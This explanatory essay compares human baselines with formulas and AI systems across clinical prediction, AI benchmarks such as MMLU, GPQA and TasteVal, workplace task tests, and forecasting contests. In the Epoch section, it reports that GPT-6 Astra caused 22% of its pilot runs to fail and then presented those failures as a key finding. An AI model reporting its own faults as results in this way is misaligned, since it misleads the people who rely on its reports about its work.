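Formulas do better than clinicians partly because they are free of noise, giving the same facts the same weight every time. Their weights are also fitted to recorded outcomes, while clinicians often never learn what happened to a patient. The same advantages would help explain why simple statistical models beat Tetlock's experts and the lawyers who predicted Supreme Court rulings.

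Experts have always had a good reply, and Meehl himself gave the best-known version. If an equation predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, as he does nearly every week, someone who knows that he broke his leg this morning would be right to ignore it. Real patients also have rare, decisive circumstances that nobody thought to include in the formula, and a clinician who meets the patient can notice them.

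Clinicians see exceptions like the broken leg too often. Suppose a formula is right in 80% of ordinary cases, and one patient in 100 has an exceptional fact that makes it wrong. A clinician overrules the formula for ten of the 100 patients, including that one, but the other nine are ordinary cases. The formula would have been right for 7.2 of the ten on average. The clinician is right for the exceptional patient and, by luck, for an average of 1.8 of the others, a total of 2.8. Overruling a yes-or-no prediction improves accuracy only when the formula is more likely wrong than right, and few facts about a patient are as decisive as a broken leg.

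In the studies covered by the Minnesota notes, formulas had a larger advantage over clinicians when the clinicians had an interview with the patient (an effect size of 0.2) than when they did not (0.07). Neither training nor experience made a measurable difference to this advantage. The interview result counts against the idea that clinicians are good at finding exceptions, since interviews are when unusual facts come out. Interviews seem to have supplied vivid details that clinicians weighed too heavily. Doctors in the Chicago hospice study similarly made worse forecasts for the patients they knew best.

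Clinicians are still needed. A formula exists only where somebody has recorded enough outcomes to fit one, and it can't decide which questions to ask or notice that a patient looks ill. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* defines both methods as ways of combining a given set of data, and concludes that the mechanical method is almost always as good or better. That conclusion provides little evidence about who should collect the data, and collecting it is much of what doctors do.

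### One doctor, many error rates

Case mix can change a doctor's error rate even when the doctor's skill stays the same. For example, one doctor might miss 2% of straightforward illnesses and 50% of difficult ones. A colleague who is more thorough, but who also diagnoses disease where there is none, might get 4% of straightforward cases and 20% of difficult ones wrong. The table shows the error rates that five researchers would report for these two doctors.

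| What the researcher measures | First doctor | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to a clinic where 4% of cases are difficult | 4% | 5% |
| Clinic patients with at least one error in four visits | 15% | 17% |
| A test set in which half the cases are difficult | 26% | 12% |
| Autopsies in which three quarters of the cases were difficult | 38% | 16% |
| Difficult cases only | 50% | 20% |

Published rates of diagnostic error seem to depend on which patients are studied. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (2026) gives a range of 5–13% for outpatients and 5–23% for inpatients, but notes that earlier studies mostly covered high-risk groups, such as patients who were readmitted, went into intensive care or died. *An Analysis of 60 Years of Autopsy Data from Zhejiang University* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 4,140 autopsies in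 Hangzhou, China, and found that the clinical diagnosis was wrong in 46.38% of them overall and in 73.82% of those from 2000 to 2009. A change in which patients were autopsied seems a likelier explanation for the higher recent rate than a decline in medical care.

A head-to-head test on the same cases removes the differences in denominator and selection, but the mix of cases can still determine who does better. The colleague in the table makes less than half as many errors on the test set but slightly more in the clinic. A clinic manager who relied on the test would hire the colleague. That could still be the right choice if the difficult illnesses are the deadly ones, because which patients the errors affect would then matter more than how many errors there are.

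## How benchmark designers choose and test their human experts

The human score on an AI benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems, depends on how the designers set up the test as heavily as a doctor's measured error rate depends on which patients researchers count. The designers decide whom to recruit, how many people to test, how much time, help and pay to offer, which statistic to report for the group, and when to hold the test. Several of these decisions can change the human score by tens of percentage points while the AI stays the same.

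### What the MMLU and GPQA expert scores measured

For several years, AI developers compared new models with human experts on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and GPQA. MMLU's expert score is an estimate, and GPQA's is a by-product of checking the questions.

Hendrycks and colleagues introduced MMLU, a benchmark of about 16,000 questions, many from real exams, in 57 subjects, in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). They estimated expert accuracy without having a group of experts sit the test. Where an exam had published results, they used the score of a candidate at the 95th percentile, which was about 87% for the US medical licensing exam. Otherwise, they made an educated guess. The average was 89.8%, which describes a team of top candidates, one for each subject, better than any one person.

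The people who did take the test were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. They scored 34.5%, and guessing would have scored 25%. In 2020, the language model GPT-3 scored 43.9%, which was above the measured human baseline but less than half the estimated expert score.

GPQA, which Rein and colleagues released in 2023, has 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry that are meant to be hard to answer even with a search engine. Two experts who had or were studying for a PhD in the field tried each question, and so did skilled people from other fields, who could search the web and spent more than half an hour on average. The experts scored 65% and the outsiders 34%. But the experts were also checking for bad questions, so a wrong answer could mean that the expert had made a mistake or that the question was flawed. Leaving out clear mistakes that the experts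 recognised afterwards raised their score to 74%.

Developers usually report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. Rein and colleagues chose these largely because the experts had answered them correctly and most of the outsiders had not. This gave the original experts an unfair advantage on the subset, where they scored about 81%. In 2024, OpenAI recruited new experts with PhDs to answer the same questions, and they scored about 70%. OpenAI's o1 model scored 78%, which beat the new experts but not the original ones.

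By the end of 2025, the leading models scored above 90% on both MMLU and GPQA Diamond. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) cite MMLU as an example of a test that loses its value as models improve, because most of its questions no longer distinguish between good models.

### Who takes the test

Recent benchmarks rely less on estimates, but they differ greatly in whom they test. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compares AI systems with specialists on eight research tasks, such as choosing the data for training a language model. The person or AI being tested decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A separate AI system writes and runs the code, and it is the same for every participant. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 researchers who had direct experience of their task's subject and had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind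 and the University of Oxford.

Burnell and colleagues want to cover the full range of human ability, so their framework proposes testing a representative sample of educated adults on ten broad mental faculties, such as attention, memory and reasoning. An AI that scored above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample on each. One at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues would still want further evidence before drawing conclusions, because no practical sample includes the full extent of human ability.

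Neither group could replace the other, because hardly anyone in a representative sample has trained a language model, and machine-learning researchers are a poor guide to the general population's memory and attention.

Seniority matters within a profession too. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes a test of twelve accountants by Mercor, a company that supplies human experts to AI developers. The accountants worked through four month-end closes, searching a company's files for the right numbers and delivering a table of results. Barton calls them junior, although all were licensed and they averaged about five and a half years' experience. They scored about 37%. The task writers had expected 30% from a junior accountant and 55% from a mid-level one. If the task writers were right about that gap, hiring mid-level accountants would have raised the baseline by 25 points.

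Designers can also compare AI with the best human performers, as the research group Epoch AI did with the strategy video game Slay the Spire. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its games at the basic difficulty. At the hardest setting it won 17%, while top players win an estimated 85%. Average players would presumably have been much easier to match.

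### How many people, and which score represents them

The twelve accountants in the accounting study scored between 0% and about 90%, so their average is only a rough estimate of how accountants perform in general. If their individual scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 15 points. That hardly affects the comparison with Claude Opus 5, which scored 100% on all twenty of its attempts, but it makes it harder to tell when AI overtook the average accountant. According to Barton, this happened in spring 2025 with OpenAI's o3.

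Whether a designer reports the experts' average or best result matters even more, because it can change whether the AI appears to beat them. GPT-5 scored about 69% on the same tasks, nearly twice the accountants' average but well below their best results.

For *TasteVal*, at least two researchers attempted each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn took the best attempt as the expert baseline. This baseline tends to rise as more people attempt the task. They gave each AI model six attempts per task and averaged the results. By contrast, *ForecastBench* uses the median forecast of its superforecasters. Burnell and colleagues prefer a percentile to the top score in their sample, because it is hard to estimate how uncertain a maximum is.

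Designers must also decide what to measure. *TasteVal*'s main measure is how much computing time a participant needs to reach a given result. It compares two runs at the final score of the weaker one:

Compute multiplier = expert's computing time ÷ model's computing time

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), which means that it needed, in effect, about 17 hours of computing to reach the final score that the best human attempt reached in 40. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. But when Jaffe and Sherburn compared the quality of the final results and ignored computing time, the models' scores relative to the expert doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

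ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a system explores and solves unfamiliar environments, also compares systems with humans on efficiency. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation reports that the model beat the human baseline for efficient use of actions on 96% of the levels. That baseline differs from one that only records whether people can solve the levels.

### Time, tools and preparation

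*TasteVal* gave its researchers unusually good conditions. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each researcher to study the field for 4 to 16 hours and write a short literature review before starting the task. At that stage, the researchers had only a general description of the problem. People and models then had the same limits of 40 hours of computing on one high-end processor and 120 hours overall. The researchers could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The preparation probably made them harder to beat, but nobody attempted the tasks without it, so its effect is unknown.

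Jaffe and Sherburn tested how two models performed with less information. In the main test, participants could check each attempt's score on a validation set, a sample of data similar to the data that decided their final score. On four tasks, the researchers withheld the validation set, its scores and the scoring method from the models. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Opus 5.0 thus went from slightly more efficient than the human baseline to about half as efficient, although with only four tasks the drop was not statistically significant. This comparison was unfair to the AI, because the human experts had always worked with the scores. In real research, neither side would usually have such a clear measure of progress.

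With time held equal, a human attempt cost $9,123 on average, most of it salary at $119 an hour, while an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282. Jaffe and Sherburn expect that the AI could do much better if as much money were spent on it. A company deciding whether to give a project to people or to an AI would want to compare them at equal cost, but a scientist asking which designs better experiments might prefer to hold the computing time equal.

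The accountants had worse conditions than they would have had at work, with no colleagues to ask and no background knowledge of the company. One overlooked number could ruin a score because later figures depended on it. A task author whom Barton quotes called the traps realistic but added that "the conditions and the scoring are what drove the results". Most human attempts took between half an hour and three hours, while Claude finished each attempt in under ten minutes. The study shows that AI is faster and more accurate at this kind of work, but not how often an accounting department, with a second person checking the figures, would make the same mistakes.

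Burnell and colleagues call for identical test conditions for humans and AI, but even these can be hard to define. They also want to test an AI system with whatever tools its developer has built into it, because that is how people will use it. They acknowledge that this is a little like calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator.

### Pay and effort

None of these benchmarks tested similar people at different rates of pay, so their results don't show how much pay affects the baseline. But low effort can easily look like low ability, and a score alone isn't enough to tell them apart. The Mechanical Turk workers scored 34.5% on MMLU, close to the 25% they would have scored by guessing. Some may not have known the answers, and others may not have tried very hard to work them out.

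*TasteVal* paid for reading time, which is one way to encourage effort. Another is to offer a bonus for good results, like the £1,000 that the expert persuaders could win in the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues.

### The date of the test

A comparison between people and AI can go out of date within months. *TasteVal*'s recent trend implies that the best model three months before Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of about 1.15, roughly level with the best human attempt. On the accounting tasks, the leading models went from below the accountants' average to a perfect score in about eighteen months.

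Human baselines also become outdated as people's tools change. The researchers in *TasteVal* relied on Claude Opus 4.8 to write and run their code, and Jaffe and Sherburn note that a different coding system could change the results. A ban on AI help also becomes less realistic as more people use AI in their jobs. Mercor had planned to measure how much AI helped its accountants, but the models scored perfectly on their own, so a person could not improve their scores. Barton therefore compares AI with accountants working without it, and working that way may soon be unusual.

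### Comparing AI with a standard of work

Some designers compare AI's work with the standard that an employer or client would accept. In October and November 2026, Epoch AI published two reports on whether AI could do the jobs of Epoch's own staff. For the October report, it gave six models eleven tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data centre research and research planning. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

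Epoch's staff graded work by Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra by hand, against the requirements they would apply to a colleague's. The models met 65% of the requirements on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) still consider this a failure, because Epoch would have rejected every piece or sent it back for revision. The 35% that the models missed may also be the hardest part. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

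The November report, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), reached the same conclusion about newer models, finding that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, so whether an AI matches a human worker depends on which worker it is compared with, even within one organisation.

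A manager can use Epoch's standard to judge whether work is good enough to use. But the standard is what Epoch expects of its employees, not a score they achieved, so it is not strictly a human baseline. An employee with one attempt and no feedback might also miss some of the requirements. A model that meets 82% of the requirements is therefore 18 points short of Epoch's standard, but it may be closer than that to a typical employee's first draft.

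Epoch also dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. If it had stayed as a twelfth task with equal weight and a full score, an average of 65% on the other eleven would have risen to about 68%. Removing solved tasks keeps a test informative but hides some of the progress it was meant to measure.

In the Remote Labor Index, evaluators compare an AI's work on real freelance projects with what a paid professional delivered, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The main result is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. This is close to the choice a client faces, but the AI faces a harder test on projects where the professional was better.

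A published discovery is a much higher standard. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, which tests whether AI can find a new machine-learning technique as good as one in a recent paper it has never seen. AI's best attempts achieved 15% of the improvement in the paper. Researchers mostly publish ideas that worked, so this baseline is one success picked from an unknown number of attempts across the field.

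The results of InnovationEval and *TasteVal* seem to conflict on whether AI can match human researchers because the two benchmarks test different things. Jaffe and Sherburn classified the solutions that people and models submitted to *TasteVal* by originality. Of the human solutions, 20% followed an existing recipe, 72% combined known methods and 8% made an important change to a known method. Neither the people nor the models invented a new component. AI can therefore beat good researchers at a few days of careful improvement and still fall far short of developing a technique worth a paper.

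The table summarises these choices.

| Benchmark | People compared with AI | Number | Conditions | Score used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (2020) | Top candidates in existing exams | None tested for the benchmark | Those of each exam | 95th percentile, or a guess |
| GPQA (2023) | Experts with or studying for a PhD | Two per question | Also checking the questions for faults | Average |
| Mercor's accounting study (2026) | Licensed accountants | 12 | Alone, without AI | Average |
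| *TasteVal* (2026) | Specialist researchers | 24, at least two per task | Paid preparation, AI coder, same limits as the models | Best attempt per task |
| Cognitive framework (2026, proposed) | Representative educated adults | A large sample | Same as the AI | Percentile |
| Epoch's staff test (2026) | Epoch employees | None measured as a group | A new employee's background information | Expected standard |
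| Remote Labor Index | Paid professionals | One finished piece of work per project | Real freelance projects | Share of projects where AI is at least as good |
| InnovationEval (2026) | Authors of a published paper | One paper | Ordinary research | Improvement achieved in the paper |

### What the STREAM standard requires

Readers can account for these choices only if designers report them. STREAM, a standard by McCaslin and colleagues for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, sets minimum requirements for describing human baselines and stricter ones for full credit.

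| | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Number and qualifications | How they were recruited, and any likely bias |
| Results | A suitable summary score | Margin of error, the reason for choosing that score, and differences from the AI's test |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How participants were motivated, time typically spent, and any problems |

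The time people actually spend on a test can show that a baseline is weak when the time limit alone would not. If participants had eight hours and most left after one, the test may have measured their patience more than their knowledge. The standard also covers changes designers make for people's convenience, such as shortening the test or asking experts only about their own specialism.

McCaslin and colleagues warn that people who lack time, tools or motivation may score below their real ability, which can make a model's risk look larger than it is. Suppose motivated virologists would score 70% on a test of dangerous knowledge, but bored ones score 50%. A model that scores 60% would then wrongly appear to exceed expert level. The same mistake would make a commercial product look better than it is. A baseline can also be too strong for its purpose. A developer that compares its model only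 with the best virologist in the world may overlook that the model already knows more than most people who could misuse it.

Developers may leave out a human baseline if they explain why. Testing people may be too expensive, illegal or unsafe, or it may be uninformative because weaker models have already outscored the experts. Developers must then offer another comparison, such as a threshold set by an expert panel or another model's score. McCaslin and colleagues caution that comparing each model only with other models can hide a dangerous level of ability, because the point of comparison keeps rising. Under these rules, MMLU's 89.8% would be an alternative reference point, not a human baseline.

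Reporting was patchy when the standard came out. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked reports that three AI developers published in spring 2025 against STREAM. All three developers included several of the recommended details about their tests but were inconsistent about many others, and a few appeared in none of the reports.

### Why designers choose as they do

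Many designers run a model many times but test only two or three people per task because human experts cost more. If each of *TasteVal*'s 24 researchers made one attempt, the human testing cost about $219,000. Six attempts by Opus 5.5 at each of the eight tasks would cost about $13,500.

Suitable people are also scarce. Esposito and Zhang examined pay for more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance who do AI training and evaluation work through the platform micro1. On average, they earned 15–25% more per hour than in their main jobs. Those with the rarest credentials and hardest tasks earned 35–50% more, while routine work paid hardly any premium. The data come from a company that supplies this kind of labour, and pay is only an indirect sign of scarcity. Still, the pattern fits the difficulty benchmark designers face in recruiting hospital consultants or senior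 AI researchers, who can earn more from other work than from sitting a test.

Designers also need headroom, meaning tasks hard enough that current models don't already get full marks. Esposito and Zhang express this with a simple model of how well a question separates good AI systems from better ones:

Discriminating power = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the difficulty of the question and c is the ability of the best models. The function φ is highest when θ equals c, because a question that every model or no model can answer doesn't show any difference between them. The last term, z, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much models have already seen the question or developers have trained for it. As c rises, designers have to write harder questions. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of each question then rises faster and faster, because fewer people can write it.

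This pressure affects the human baseline. Mercor's task writers originally set out to defeat AI models, so they added details that were easy to miss and that affected one another. The accountants also made mistakes on these details, and later models learned to handle them while the accountants' score stayed the same. Jaffe and Sherburn tried to prevent this by requiring that each task let an expert do far better than a simple solution within the 40 hours of computing, and still leave plenty of room for higher scores.

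Fair human baselines may become harder to arrange. According to Barton, some benchmark tasks now take many experts tens of hours to build, and one person would need similar time and help to complete them. A fair baseline for such tasks would require a team to work for a week, which few benchmark budgets can cover.

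## AI forecasters against superforecasters and professionals

Forecasting is one of the few fields where researchers have repeatedly tested AI against people with a proven record on the task itself. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, a team of professionals was far ahead of the best AI systems in mid-2025 and almost level with them a year later. The data suggest that the best systems are now close to the best people, and may be a little behind or a little ahead. The blogger Scott Alexander went slightly further than the data support in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), where he wrote that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people at traditional forecasting questions.

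The two main comparisons use very different human baselines. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, measured superforecasters once, in 2024, and has compared every later AI system with that result. Metaculus retests its professional forecasters in most seasons.

### ForecastBench's panel of July 2024

Karger and colleagues gave 39 superforecasters 200 questions from a set of 1,000 they had prepared for AI models, with answers due on 21 July 2024. Not everyone answered every question, so the human baseline is the median of about eight forecasts per question on average, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (April 2026).

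Ninety of the 200 were market questions, which came from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The rest were dataset questions, which a program writes by filling in a template. One example is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date. Forecasters give up to eight probabilities for each dataset question, for dates from a week to ten years ahead.

For each market question, forecasters were given the market price, or the platform's crowd forecast, from ten days before the deadline. AI systems in the benchmark's main contest get the same information. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's published data, reports that the superforecasters used this information and that one of them wrote that a price of 36% looked about right.

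In this first round, people and models answered the same questions at the same time, and the superforecasters were clearly more accurate. If the best model had been as accurate as they were, a gap this large would have occurred by chance less than once in a thousand times. The leading models of the time, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, did only about as well as the median of a survey of the general public.

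### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

The superforecasters have not taken part since, while AI systems have answered new questions every two weeks. The two groups' raw Brier scores aren't comparable, because one set of questions may be easier than the other. The institute therefore adjusts each score for the difficulty of the question, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025).

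For a market question, the difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. The institute subtracts this from the forecaster's squared error, so a negative result means the forecaster did better than the market. Suppose the price is 70% and the event happens. The market's squared error is 0.09, and a forecaster who said 80% has a squared error of 0.04 and an adjusted score of −0.05. If the price had been 97%, even a forecast of 100% would have beaten the market by only 0.0009. The institute then adds the average difficulty of all market questions to everyone's score, which returns the scores to the usual range.

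For dataset questions, which have no market price, the institute fits a statistical model that treats each score as the sum of the forecaster's general accuracy and the question's difficulty. A 2026 system and the 2024 panel may have no questions in common, but they can be compared indirectly through AI models from the intervening period, which answered some of the same questions as each.

Both methods depend on an assumption that nobody can fully check without testing people again. The first assumes that market prices are about as hard to beat now as they were in July 2024. The second assumes that questions that are hard for people are equally hard for AI, but a question that requires a tedious database search could easily be hard for a person and easy for an AI.

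The overall score gives market questions as a group the same weight as dataset questions as a group. By August 2026, 57 of the superforecasters' market questions and 521 of their dataset forecasts had resolved, so each market question counted about nine times as much as a dataset forecast.

Since March 2026 the leaderboard has shown results on a new scale, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*:

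Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

A forecaster with perfect foresight scores 100% on the index, and one who gives every question a 50% probability scores 50%. The score is not the percentage of questions the forecaster got right.

A forecaster's index can change without any change in the forecasts. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6. Dominus traces the fall to newer questions, which were harder and so raised the average difficulty that the institute adds to every score. The addition is the same for everyone, so it doesn't affect the ranking, but a reader comparing the two numbers might think the superforecasters had become worse at forecasting.

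### The July 2026 finding

AI systems caught up faster than the institute's projections suggested. In October 2025 the best model, GPT-4.5, had an adjusted Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. By March 2026 the best systems had reached a Brier Index of 67.9%, compared with 70.6% for superforecasters, and Kučinskas and colleagues projected that AI would match superforecasters in May 2027, with a 95% confidence interval from April 2026 to May 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that superforecasters expected it to take longer. In a survey published in February, their median forecast was that AI would beat the benchmark's human score by 2028.

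*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2026, compared the leading systems with the superforecasters. It gave a one-sided p-value for each system, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The p-value was 0.41 for a system from Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None is close to the usual threshold of 0.05, so the data don't show a difference. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no named AI system had done before.

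Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information, and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews the reasoning and sets the final probability. Alexander estimates that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind specialised systems like this one.

When it published the result, the institute cautioned that it had last surveyed superforecasters in 2024 and that the statistical link to them becomes less reliable over time. It also cautioned that the ranking could change as more questions resolve, and that many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially, which it considers more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead. It announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but had published no results from it by early December, and the July comparison still relied on the 2024 panel.

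### Good Judgment's objections

A week after the announcement, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts to governments and businesses, replied with *Not So Fast*. The company has a direct interest in the answer, but its objections are still worth considering one by one.

The strongest objection is that the human baseline hasn't been updated since 2024. The institute agrees, and disputes only how informative the result still is. The difficulty adjustment can't account for two changes since then. Developers now know the question templates and data sources and can prepare for them, whereas the superforecasters saw them for the first time. People also have better tools. Metaculus's *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 participants in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, now a very old model, improved people's accuracy by 24–28%. A superforecaster working today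 would probably have better help than that, but might not count as a purely human baseline.

Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked mostly alone, under time pressure and with little updating. The company usually assigns at least 16 people to a question and lets them discuss it and revise their forecasts as news arrives. The Good Judgment Project's experiments showed that teams are more accurate than people working alone, so the panel probably did worse than superforecasters can. The lack of updating matters less in this comparison, because the benchmark also scores the AI systems on the forecast they submit by the deadline. But the benchmark therefore doesn't measure skill at updating, which superforecasters' clients pay for.

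The company's third complaint is about the choice of questions. It argues that nobody would hire superforecasters to predict next month's temperature in a city, and that some market questions are little different, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record or whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup. The institute partly agrees. It says that AI may have an advantage on dataset questions, which involve looking up data and working out base rates, and that market questions are in some ways the better test.

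In April, Good Judgment called some market questions dataset questions "in market clothing", but it also described market questions as the category closest to its clients' needs and called the superforecasters' lead there striking. That lead was gone by the end of June. The company had also dismissed earlier signs of parity as noise, because three of the four Google DeepMind models that had passed the superforecasters on dataset questions in March had slipped back by April. In July, 17 submissions were ahead of the superforecasters on the same preliminary leaderboard. Noise is a much less convincing explanation when so many systems are ahead at once, although systems that use the same underlying models may be right or wrong together.

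Good Judgment's last objection is that AI systems may just copy the market price. Bastani and colleagues had found that GPT-4.5 almost did. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt, and on 26 of 122 questions it submitted the price unchanged. Good Judgment writes that nobody has explored whether the newest systems do the same. Comparing those systems with the price itself partly answers the question.

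### The market price as a third comparator

A market price is a demanding benchmark because it combines the opinions of many people who gain from being right. It is also free, so anyone thinking of paying for a forecast from a person or a machine would want to know whether that forecast improves on the price.

Dominus calculated that the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 on the 57 market questions from July 2024 that have resolved, compared with 0.100 for the market. This gives the superforecasters a skill score of 0.17 relative to the market. The market's score uses prices from the day forecasts were due, ten days newer than those in the questionnaire. Dominus is pseudonymous, but the difference of 0.0173 between the two scores reproduces both leaderboard figures, the 80.3 published in April and the 75.6 published in August.

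The lead has a 95% confidence interval of 0.0016 to 0.0354, so the superforecasters' true advantage over the market could be very small or twice the estimate. The mix of questions doesn't seem to explain the lead. Forecasters of all kinds beat the market more easily when the price is near 50%, and the human set had more questions priced in the middle of the range than later sets did, but the lead hardly changed when Dominus corrected for this.

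Most AI systems do worse than the price. Dominus tested 527 entries in the benchmark and found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. None was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. The institute's own baseline models, which can't search the web, show how much the price helps:

| Forecast on market questions | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 |
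| Baseline models without the price | 51.5 |
| Baseline models with the price | 68.1 |
| The price in the prompt, copied unchanged | 70.9 |
| The price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters, July 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The baseline models were barely better than a forecaster who always says 50% when they weren't given the market price. Seeing the price made them far more accurate, but they would have done better still by copying it. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) reports a similar result from 25 rounds of the benchmark, and finds that the superforecasters added at least ten times as much information to the price as the models did.

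Cassi's system scored higher than it could have by copying either the price in the prompt or the newer price on the due date, so it must also be doing something else, unless it was lucky. Its lead over the market is 0.022, with an uncorrected p-value of 0.004. Dominus argues that no correction is necessary because the institute had singled out the system before the analysis. But the institute singled it out because it was at the top of a leaderboard with hundreds of entries, and that ranking was based largely on the same questions as the analysis. The best of several hundred entries is likely to have had some luck. The superforecasters' smaller lead doesn't have this problem, since there was only one panel of them.

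Good Judgment also reports on a *Financial Times* test of an AI system on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024. The AI did about as well as the market, but it cited market prices as a main source for its forecasts. Good Judgment says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Its example is September 2025, when they gave a rate cut a 100% chance while the market stayed in the low 90s. The Fed did cut rates, but a forecast of 92% would have had a squared error of only 0.0064. With eight scheduled decisions a year, it would take a long time to establish a lead made up of such small gains.

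The other comparison is between superforecasters and the prediction market Polymarket, with no AI involved. In Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 on 16 races the day before the election, compared with 0.101 for Polymarket. These scores assumed that the Democrat would win Alaska, where votes were still being counted. The superforecasters' lead would have been larger if the Democrat lost there. But almost the whole gap comes from four states (Iowa, Ohio, Michigan and South Carolina) where the superforecasters gave the Democrat a better chance than the market did, and the Democrat won. A national swing towards the Democrats would have helped all four forecasts at once, so the lead looks more like the result of one good judgment than of sixteen separate ones.

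### Metaculus retests its professionals

Metaculus avoids the problem of a frozen baseline by having people and machines forecast the same new questions. Its contest, now called FutureEval, is for automated forecasting systems, or bots. Metaculus also pays a team of Pro forecasters, chosen for their track record, to answer some of the questions. The bots can't see the Pros' forecasts.

Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the contest that ran from January to April 2026, with 173 bots and 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten Pros answered 99 of the questions. For the bot team, Metaculus chose the ten bots with the best results on the other questions, so that good luck on the shared ones could not help a bot get selected. It then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and compared the two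 teams.

For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the outcome that occurred to the Pros' probability for it. If the bots said 60%, the Pros said 66%, and the event happened, the bots score −9.5. Zero means the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval | Two-sided p-value |
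|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 0.036 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 0.079 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 0.001 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 0.00001 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 0.49 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.0 | 0.935 |

(The spring p-value is twice the one-sided figure that Metaculus published, and the summer interval follows from the published score and p-value.)

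The first four seasons show no improvement by the bots relative to the Pros, and other evidence from 2025 also shows that they were still well behind. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) tested models on 464 Metaculus questions and found that the best had better Brier scores than the human crowd but significantly worse scores than a group of superforecasters. By spring 2026 the gap between the bots and the Pros had almost disappeared. Nobody had compared them since the second quarter of 2025, so nobody can say whether the bots caught up steadily or all at once.

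The spring averages were close, but the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, while the bots tended to win by larger margins when they won. The scoring rule penalizes large misses heavily. If the bots give 5% to something that happens and the Pros give it 20%, the bots lose 139 points on that question. This would lower their average over 99 questions by 1.4, which is more than the whole gap for the season. The bots did better than the Pros on questions with numerical answers, of which there were only 21, and worse on the others.

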